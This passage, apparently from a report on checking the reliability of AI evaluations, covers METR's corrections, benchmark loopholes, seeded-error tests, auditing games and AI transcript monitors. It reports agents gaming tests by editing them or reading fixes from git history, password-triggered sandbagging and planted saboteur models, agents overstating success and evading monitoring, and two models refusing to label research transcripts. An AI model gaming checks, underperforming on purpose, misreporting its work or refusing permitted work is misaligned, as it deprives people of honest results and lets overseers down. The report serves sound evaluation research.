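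METR gives the date of the correction in its changelog, but it does not name the person who noticed the mistake or state when the penalty was added to the code, either there or in its longer explanation. METR calls the penalty the "original regularization", which suggests that it had been in the code since the first estimates in March 2025, almost a year before the correction.

### What readers of the data found

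METR's results and analysis code were public for at least part of that time, and outsiders who used them found other problems. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range. The best models of 2025 had horizons in that range, so passing one or two more tasks could noticeably raise a model's estimate. The task topics were also public, so a company could train its models on similar tasks.

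The post used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and the model failed all of them, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were hacking challenges, and the writer suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking.

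Open data also let readers correct the critic. The critic had written that the link between task length and success looked good only for tasks under a minute. A commenter reran METR's code without those short tasks and found almost the same slope, though the fit was looser. The critic then admitted relying on how the graph looked. A METR employee added that many different curves would show the same exponential growth in time horizons.

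Another critique, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a model from educational testing that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Four patterns of growth fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The critique misdescribed what METR's 80% horizon measures, and its writer acknowledged the mistake after METR staff replied.

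In the same discussion, a statistician who works with METR was surprised that critics had paid so little attention to a more obvious weakness. METR had estimated the length of many of the long tasks without ever timing anyone on them. The public data file marks these tasks, but the name of the field doesn't make clear that their times are estimates. The critic had used the file mostly as it stood, without looking into how METR got the times.

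METR had already discussed this weakness. In a list of the method's limitations, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR might be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 (METR). The author also has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's published range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a 20% error would not have made the estimate look implausible.

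METR's own staff also made the largest corrections. In January 2026, they removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of another 40, usually because the instructions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. They also added 73 tasks. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

| Issue | Who raised it publicly | Likely effect of a correction on the 50% horizon |
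|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep curves | METR | A fall of up to 20% for recent models |
| Faulty tasks, together with the addition of new ones | METR | Changes from −57% to +55%, partly due to chance |
| Few tasks of one to four hours | An outside critic | Unknown, and possible in either direction |
| Estimated and noisy task lengths | METR staff | A fall of perhaps 30% for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
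| Choice of curve | Outside critics and METR staff | A fall of up to 35% for recent models |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. In the last and oddest case, Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's analysis of its modelling choices, changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The best-fitting curve is steeper without those failures on short tasks, so it crosses the 50% line at a shorter task length.

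Outsiders mostly found problems in what they could see: the number of tasks, their lengths and the shape of the curve. They had little chance of finding scoring errors in private tasks. They had a better chance of finding the penalty, which was in the analysis code, but neither critique mentions it, even though their writers examined the model closely. People who download code often want to test an idea of their own, and may never check the settings already in it.

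Critics also make mistakes when they don't look closely enough. METR staff accepted the criticism in the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* that METR had too few long tasks. But the post also said, incorrectly, that METR had not tested Claude Code or Codex, and it now carries a correction.

METR's larger task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of them have human timings. Since May 2026, METR has warned readers that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

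### The git-history loophole

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported a fault in its environment on the benchmark's public GitHub page. Some copies of the projects' code contained git entries from after the bug was fixed, so an agent could search the history and read the human fix.

Teams that submit results to the SWE-bench leaderboard publish their agents' logs. Outside reviewers could therefore search old runs for the commands that reveal later changes, and estimate how many passes to discount without paying to run the models again. This search can miss an agent that found the answer in an unexpected way, but anyone can repeat it.

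The warning did not prevent the same problem elsewhere. SWE-Bench Pro came out in the same month, and agents tested on it could also copy solutions from stored history. Datacurve drew attention to the problem eight months later.

### Standards for outside evaluators

Evaluators have begun to agree on conditions for their work. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, promotes outside audits of AI companies and has proposed levels of assurance for those audits. An international network of government institutes, including those of the UK and the US, has run joint tests to compare methods.

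Joint tests come closest to checking the instrument, because two institutes that get different scores for the same model have a reason to compare their setups. Rules on independence and access make it easier for an evaluator to find and report a broken grader, but someone still has to inspect the grader, and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues is more useful for that.

### What a reviewer may see and publish

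METR depends in several ways on the companies it reviews. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Staff also move between the two sides. Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the original time-horizon paper lists an author who worked on it at METR but had since moved to Anthropic. Such people know how the companies work, but they may be reluctant to offend former colleagues or future employers.

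Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. The two organisations also had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for sensitive information before publication. METR reworded one minor point in the March review as a result and changed nothing in the May review.

The veto was less of a threat than it sounds because METR could say publicly that a review was under way, and people would have asked why if none had appeared. METR's later pilot with several companies lacked this protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.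 The report states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Readers can't tell from it whether a company with worse results dropped out.

METR accepted these terms in return for better evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the project's deeper access and broader analysis let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. A reviewer who insisted on full freedom to publish might have seen much less.

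Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

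## Checks with hidden known answers

METR found real faults in Anthropic's staff survey, but nobody knows how many it missed in the rest of the evidence. The same is true of most of the checkers described so far. A reviewer who reports three errors may have found all of them or only a tenth, and readers can't tell which.

Measuring what a reviewer misses requires cases whose answers someone already knows. Whoever keeps this blind set compares the reviewer's report with the known answers to calculate the reviewer's recall and rate of false alarms. Researchers do a version of this when they validate a transcript scanner against human labels. OpenAI's engineers judged SWE-Bench Pro tasks before seeing the pipeline's analysis, but this wasn't a check against known answers because nobody knew the right ones.

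A keeper also lets an organisation compare reviewers fairly. It could give the same blind set to its curators, its internal auditors and an outside firm, and see who catches the most. Without a keeper, it has to choose between them on reputation and anecdote.

Checks with hidden known answers have taken four forms. The people who hold the answers have kept tasks from the public, planted errors for a checker to find, altered tasks so that no honest attempt can pass, or given a model a secret property and asked auditors to identify it.

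### Private tasks

A model that has memorised published tasks should do better on them than on similar tasks it has never seen. METR can test for this because it has published only 34 of the 228 tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It has asked that nobody train on those 34, which include 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems.

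When METR recalculated its estimates using only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR doubts that this is memorisation, although it looks like it. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Almost all of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. RE-Bench tasks require the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also did well on optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests.

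The comparison can't settle the question, because every RE-Bench task is public. Removing the public tasks removes all tasks of that kind, so scores would drop both for a model that is good at optimisation and for one that remembers the public tasks. A keeper who wanted to tell the two apart would publish a random selection of each kind of task, though five tasks would still be too few for a firm answer.

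Keeping tasks private also does nothing to repair a bad grader, and it leaves fewer people in a position to notice one.

### Seeded errors

To seed errors, a keeper takes items believed to be sound, puts a recorded fault into some of them, mixes those with the unaltered items, and gives the full set to a checker.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026) used this method to compare three ways of checking research claims against recorded evidence: a deterministic program that applies fixed rules, a language model acting as judge, and a similar judge with a calculator. All three received the same evidence, which contained 553 planted faults. The program found all 553, the judge without a calculator found 342 (62%), and the judge with a calculator found 319 (58%).

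The scoring counted a fault as found only if the checker identified that particular fault. Otherwise, a checker could get credit for rejecting a faulty item for an unrelated reason, and one that rejected everything would have perfect recall.

The program's perfect score includes 360 faults held out from development, so tuning to familiar examples can't explain it. The score is still less decisive than it looks, because fixed rules catch only the kinds of fault that someone has written a rule for.

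*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) planted some faults that are harder to catch with rules. In 25 items from scientific computing, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report, so a program that compared these documents would find no mismatch. An AI auditor that read each item four times flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound account of the fault in 21. It found the faults by working out the answer from the code and inputs, in one case getting 1 where the report had 1,000.

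A recall figure therefore applies to the kinds of fault in the blind set. It also has a margin of error, which is wide when the set is small. If a checker finds 16 of 20 seeded errors, its recall is p = 16/20 = 0.8. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96. With n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The checker may be missing one error in 12 or two in five. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 250 seeds.

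The keeper can use recall to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the same checker finds 40 real errors in the test. At 80% recall, the test had about 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, so about ten remain. At the ends of the interval for recall, the total would be about 43 or 69, which leaves about three to 29 errors unfound. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

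### Estimating unseen errors without a key

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed, without planting any, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Each reviewer goes through the whole test alone. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists.

The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or two thirds. If the reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the first reviewer should have found about two thirds of all the errors in the test. The estimated total is therefore

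40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about ten remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For example, if a test has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and two reviewers each find 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, each will find about 35 + 5 = 40 errors. About 25 errors will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 errors. The reviewers have found 55 between them, so they conclude that about nine remain, when the real number is 45.

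When reviewers find many of the same errors because those errors are obvious, the large overlap misleads them into thinking they are thorough. SWE-bench's curators would have had this problem, because they all assumed that a test taken from the original fix was fair.

The formula greatly overestimates the number of unseen errors when two reviewers look for different things, because their lists will overlap little even if each is nearly complete for the kind of error it covers. The two audits of Terminal-Bench 2, for example, looked mostly for opposite kinds of fault.

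Planting known errors can expose a blind spot that reviewers share. If two reviewers both miss eight of ten subtle planted errors, they learn that they are bad at finding errors of that kind. This only works for the kinds of error that someone thinks to plant.

### Impossible tasks

If nobody can honestly pass a task, any pass means the grader is faulty or the agent cheated. Similarly, an agent that did nothing scored 38% on part of τ-bench, which showed that the grader was faulty.

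In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made programming tasks impossible by having a language model change the tests to contradict the instructions. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 from a function that should return 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

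Agents could see and edit the tests but were instructed to leave them alone and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter one-off problems.

The 54% figure is firmer, because no program can satisfy two contradictory tests without cheating, so every pass on those tasks is a violation. A pass on a one-off task is less certain to be a violation, because some of SWE-bench Verified's tests require details that aren't in the issue. If someone changes such a detail in a test that the agent can read, an agent that follows the test may not be contradicting its instructions.

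Zhong and colleagues knew that some of their planted faults might not work, so they ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the original human fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two patches passed. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

These tasks are useful to a keeper mainly because they supply thousands of transcripts in which the agent is known to have cheated. Zhong and colleagues gave AI monitors 2,371 of these transcripts from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% of the cheating, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%. On the shorter problems, the monitors caught 86 to 89%. They sometimes missed a case because the agent had given a plausible reason for doing what the wrong test required.

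CAISI and AISI did not publish measured detection rates for their own searches for cheating. The rates above don't carry over directly, because the institutes used different monitors on different tasks, but they make it plausible that a monitor reading long, complicated transcripts misses around half of what it is meant to detect.

Agents can help find broken tests if they have a way to report them. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In an ordinary evaluation, a curator could inspect the tasks on which agents ask for help.

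### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains some models to have a secret property, and another team tries to find out which models have it. The planted fault is in the model instead of the test, but the game still measures how well the auditors find faults, under conditions close to their real work.

Anthropic ran a check of this kind on its pre-release model audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations using the same settings as in a real audit. A researcher who plays a similar part in real audits then had two hours to study the results.

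The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%. The automated agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts left that evidence out. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

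Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But finding three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 44%, by the same formula as before. Treutlein and colleagues also made the game fairly easy by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

UK AISI set a harder problem in its game on sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do and so scores too low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless their input contained a hidden password. The other three did not sandbag, but the opposing team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion.

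The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. They caught Cedar, whose scores rose sharply on many tests after it was trained on a single correct answer. They also cleared one honest model. But they lost confidence in their one earlier correct verdict, that Oak was a sandbagger, so they finished with two right out of five. They ran out of time to try the training on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed Oak.

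The training was better at correcting scores than at identifying which models were sandbagging. It brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This may not matter to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do.

Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate, because they had one team of auditors and only ten models, including five from a practice round. The gap between one right out of five at AISI and five out of five at Anthropic is not evidence that Anthropic has better auditors, because AISI's auditors faced opponents who were trying to beat them.

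Testing on more models gives steadier figures. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per run. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

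That 58.0% is an average of very different results. With the same tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The keeper's way of planting a fault can therefore change recall more than the choice of tool. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The interval around that figure runs from about 40% to 89%, without accounting for how Anthropic planted the behaviours.

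### What blind tests found in other laboratories

Crime and drug-testing laboratories have decades of experience with hidden known answers. Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples with known contents. Most of these tests are announced, so the analysts know they are being tested.

In older comparisons, laboratories did worse when they didn't know they were being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) summarises a US study from 1977 in which laboratories received some samples marked as tests and others disguised as routine work. They produced more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised samples. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both kinds of sample to 50 commercial laboratories.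 Results were again less accurate for the disguised samples, with more drugs apparently missed, though Davis and colleagues had serious difficulty comparing the two kinds of test.

Announced tests may also be too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines the commercial tests in which firearms examiners decide whether the same gun fired two bullets. Error rates are usually 1% or less, and the president of the company that sells the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In a 2023 test, none of the bullets in question came from the known gun, and examiners wrongly declared a match 19.2% of the time, not counting one obvious comparison. That test was also announced, so secrecy can't explain the result. A blind test with easy cases would have been just as uninformative as the usual announced one.

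Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has gone further than most laboratories by having its quality staff invent cases, complete with fake names and police paperwork, and hide them in the normal workload. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts had completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, all with satisfactory results. If the cases were typical, the true error rate is probably below one in 300. However, that figure combines very different kinds of work. The biology section had completed only 16 cases, and a section that makes a mistake in 17% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of completing 16 without a mistake.

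"Satisfactory" was also a generous standard. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, later found no wrong matches or exclusions among Houston's blind firearms cases. But examiners had answered "inconclusive" in 225 (42.5%) of the 529 comparisons where the right answer was a match or an exclusion. (The published figure is 40.3% because its denominator includes 29 items unfit for comparison.) When the bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns, 74% of the answers were inconclusive. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of those answers may have been appropriately cautious. Announced tests rarely include such evidence, and would not have shown how often examiners answer "inconclusive".

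Blind cases also test the steps around the analysis. In one Houston case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, and the laboratory added a third check. An announced test sent directly to the analyst would not have revealed the oversight.

A blind programme that finds no errors may lose its support. The US Department of Transportation (2017) stopped requiring employers to send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories from January 2018. According to AlcoPro (2017), a testing supplier, the department was satisfied by 25 years without a false positive. That record is reassuring for people who could lose their jobs over a false positive, but it doesn't show how often laboratories missed drugs, an error that Davis and colleagues had found more often than false positives in blind samples.

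### Wrong keys, leaked keys and unrealistic faults

The person who keeps the hidden answers can be wrong. Every unexpected result in Houston's first three years came from a mistake in preparing the case. In one, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample, so the analyst was right.

The same thing happened in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. The AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, an apparent false alarm rate of 16%. A closer reading showed that eight of the flags were right. Moving those eight items to the faulty group leaves four false alarms among 66 items, or 6%. A keeper should therefore treat every disagreement as a possible error in the key and have someone who knows neither answer look at it.

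Test-takers can also recognise a hidden test or find its answers. Analysts recognised 51 of Houston's 901 completed cases as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test, charges a dollar for a wrong guess, and uses what it learns to make later cases more convincing. Scale AI caught AI models looking up benchmark answers on the internet, and NIST reports that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

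The hardest problem to fix is that planted faults may be unlike real ones. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) argues that planting a fault requires knowing which faults to plant. It instead audited five safety benchmarks and recorded every failure that occurred in the process, including those introduced during repairs. These faults are real, but the result is a case study with no count of what the audit missed.

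A keeper can get some of both by using old versions of repaired benchmarks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The keeper could give a new reviewer the original tasks and count how many of the known faults the reviewer catches. These are real faults that curators made. The measured recall would probably still be too high, because the answer key contains only faults that somebody has already found, and an AI reviewer may have read about the repairs in training.

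Someone also has to hold the answer key and have time for the work. In Houston, a quality division does this, separate from the laboratory sections and reporting directly to the centre's executives. Five people take part, though one does most of the work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Houston aims for blind cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly output. In an AI company, a measurement team or an internal auditor could hold the key, except when the blind set tests their own work. The key holder would also have to remove planted faults before anyone calculated a score for publication, because any left in could make the score wrong.

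Of these experiments, Anthropic's sabotage game comes closest to a company seeding faults in its own evaluations. Anthropic planted bad models in a trial run of its real audit and learned that it could not rely on the automated summary. In their games, neither Anthropic nor AISI planted a broken grader or a wrong answer key to see whether the usual reviewers would notice. Companies and institutes may do this privately, but until one publishes the results, outsiders can't say how many instrument errors its reviewers miss.

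## Checks by AI systems

The main argument for AI checkers is that evaluations have become too large for people to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Even the lower figure is about 75 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute two and a half working years.

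Tasks also call for more kinds of expertise than any one reviewer has. The specialists who write them are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, according to Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, and general annotators don't know enough to fill the gaps. A language model has some knowledge of most fields and costs little to run.

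AI checkers are also improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured AI checkers' recall, the share of errors they find, on papers that evaluate economic and social policies. Recall rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. The 99% comes from test cases with a single error each. The paper measured precision on an older model, so the best checker might still raise many false alarms.

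Usually, AI does the first pass and people review what it flags. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and CAISI's search of its transcripts both worked roughly this way.

### Questions that the wrong models get right

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method that uses only data on which models answered which questions correctly, not the text of the questions.

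They start from an assumption that most leaderboards make without stating it, that a model's average score captures its ability. If so, the chance that a model answers a question correctly follows the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

p = σ(θ − z)

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's curve. Under this formula, a better model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too. If the stronger models tend to miss a question that weaker ones get right, the answer key may be wrong.

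Suppose 80 models take a test, and 40 of them get an ordinary question right. Only 12 get another question right. If 10 of those 12 also got the ordinary question right, the other question is probably just hard. If only two of them did, something is odd. To measure this, count the models that got both questions right (a), only the ordinary one (b), only the other one (c), and neither (d). The sign of ad − bc shows whether success on one goes with success on the other. For the hard question it is

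10 × 38 − 30 × 2 = 320,

and for the odd one it is

2 × 30 − 38 × 10 = −320.

Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each question. The first is its average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous variable passes a cutoff. The second, the scalability coefficient, compares the sum of the question's covariances with the others to the sum expected by chance. The third, the item-total correlation, measures how closely success on the question follows the total score. All three should be positive, so the questions with the lowest values are the most suspicious.

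The team ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by the tetrachoric statistic. People with relevant knowledge, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that another group had already cleaned up, the reviewer found 16 more bad questions. In the Thai benchmark, text-recognition software had misread the numeral for seven as three, which removed the correct option from a question. A safety benchmark asked in slang for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

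The method takes about a minute per benchmark once the scores exist, but it needs scores from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models, made by at least ten organisations. AISI had nine models in its transcript study and CAISI had 14 on Cybench, so a safety team with a private test will rarely have enough. The method also can't assess a question that every model fails, because the correlations need some models to pass. It can therefore miss impossible tasks, which caused much of the trouble in SWE-bench. It can also wrongly flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest.

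Truong and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, check the first 100 questions of GSM8K for faults, using the answer keys and some models' answers. About 30 of the questions were faulty, nearly all because the grader rejected a correct answer in a different format, such as "$7.00" for "$7". When o1 flagged a question as faulty, it was right 98% of the time. The conditions were easy, since o1 could solve the problems itself and was given the rejected answers.

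### Comparing the parts of a task

Agent tasks have more parts that can conflict with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which compares four of them: the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's configuration.

BenchGuard gives a language model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment in a single prompt. The model identifies from the instructions what an agent must produce, then checks whether the reference solution produces it correctly and whether the grading script tests for it. Next, it looks for gaps and contradictions in the instructions, and for missing software or wrong file paths in the environment. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding includes a severity, a confidence score and the lines that support it.

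Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped validate. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 of the defects it found. An agent that followed the instructions would fail one task because they specified a heart recording sampled at 1,000 Hz, while the reference solution read a different file, sampled at 100 Hz. It would fail another because the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

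Those 12 confirmations prove that BenchGuard finds real faults that experts had missed, but they don't show what share of faults it finds, because BenchGuard itself supplied the list of suspected faults. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a better test of that share. Experts working independently had revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. BenchGuard exactly matched 20 of them (83.3%) when the team pooled findings from five models. The audit cost less than $15.

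BenchGuard did much worse with a single model. Wang and colleagues report that it matched 13 of the 24 issues with Claude Opus 4.6 alone, while their own tool found 15 with the same model. Half of their tool's findings matched a known issue exactly, compared with 39% of BenchGuard's. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults that the experts missed, so true precision could be higher.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

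Wang and colleagues' tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses agents instead of a single prompt. One agent gathers a benchmark's files into a standard layout, and another inspects them with ordinary command-line tools. The tool rates each issue as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it, or major if it makes the task unsolvable. It reads only the task in static mode, and also reads transcripts and test results from earlier attempts in trajectory mode.

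In static mode, the tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest for maths benchmarks (13.2%) and highest for safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%). About half of the issues in safety and alignment benchmarks concerned grading, which often depends on another language model or a complicated rubric.

People reviewed 56 of the major issues and fully agreed with 73% of them. If that rate held for all the major issues, and each flagged task had one issue, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major fault. However, the sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks, and any faults the tool missed would raise the figure. The tool found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 fixed in a batch of repairs.

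Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is limited evidence that the tasks were broken, because removing sound but hard tasks also raises the average. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, and an auditor wrongly discards ten sound but very hard ones, of which the model passed two. The score rises to 68 out of 90, or 76%. An auditor that reads failed attempts could easily mistake hard tasks for broken ones. Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that agents' failures don't explain the extra issues that trajectory mode finds. Scores on repaired tasks would be more convincing, since a repair removes only the fault and keeps the difficulty.

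On average, static mode rated as major only 53% of the issues that trajectory mode rated as major. Wang and colleagues see this overlap as support for static audits, but it also means that a team that reads only the task files may miss nearly half of the major issues that the transcripts would reveal.

### How many flags are real

Searching transcripts for cheating is harder in one respect, because most transcripts contain none. METR (2025) had no ground truth for testing its own AI monitors, so it built a dataset, MALT, from agents' attempts at its tasks. People labelled examples of reward hacking (cheating to get a better score), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and harmless runs.

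In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged and compared the auditors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

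The sandbagging figure may not apply to real cases, because researchers had typically told the models to sabotage their work and then deleted that instruction from the written reasoning. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts.

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low. But suppose an auditor with 98% recall reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1%, or 100, are faulty. It flags

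0.98 × 100 = 98

faulty transcripts and

0.05 × 9,900 = 495

sound ones. Only 98 of the 593 flags are real, about one in six. In general, if r is recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of transcripts that are faulty,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The table shows how much depends on b and f when recall is 98%.

| Faulty share | False-alarm rate | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are real |
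|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 2% | 5% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 25% | 5% | 2,450 | 375 | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The 2% row is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents evading monitoring at a similar rate. The 25% row is closer to the rate of faulty benchmark tasks that Wang and colleagues report. The same auditor would look far more precise when checking tasks than when checking transcripts, because faulty tasks are more common.

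The flags are useful even though only one in six is correct. A team that reads the 593 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000 does 94% less reading and misses two faulty ones. It can reduce the work further by counting flags per task, since a loophole usually affects many attempts at the same task. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and all the faulty ones come from five tasks, 20 from each. Each of those five tasks would get about 24 flags, while a typical sound task would get only five. Counting flags works less well if the auditor keeps making the same mistake about a task, such as treating permitted web searches as cheating.

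Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are well suited to estimating how common misconduct is, but not to catching every case. The flag rate in the example is 5.93%, and subtracting the expected false alarms gives

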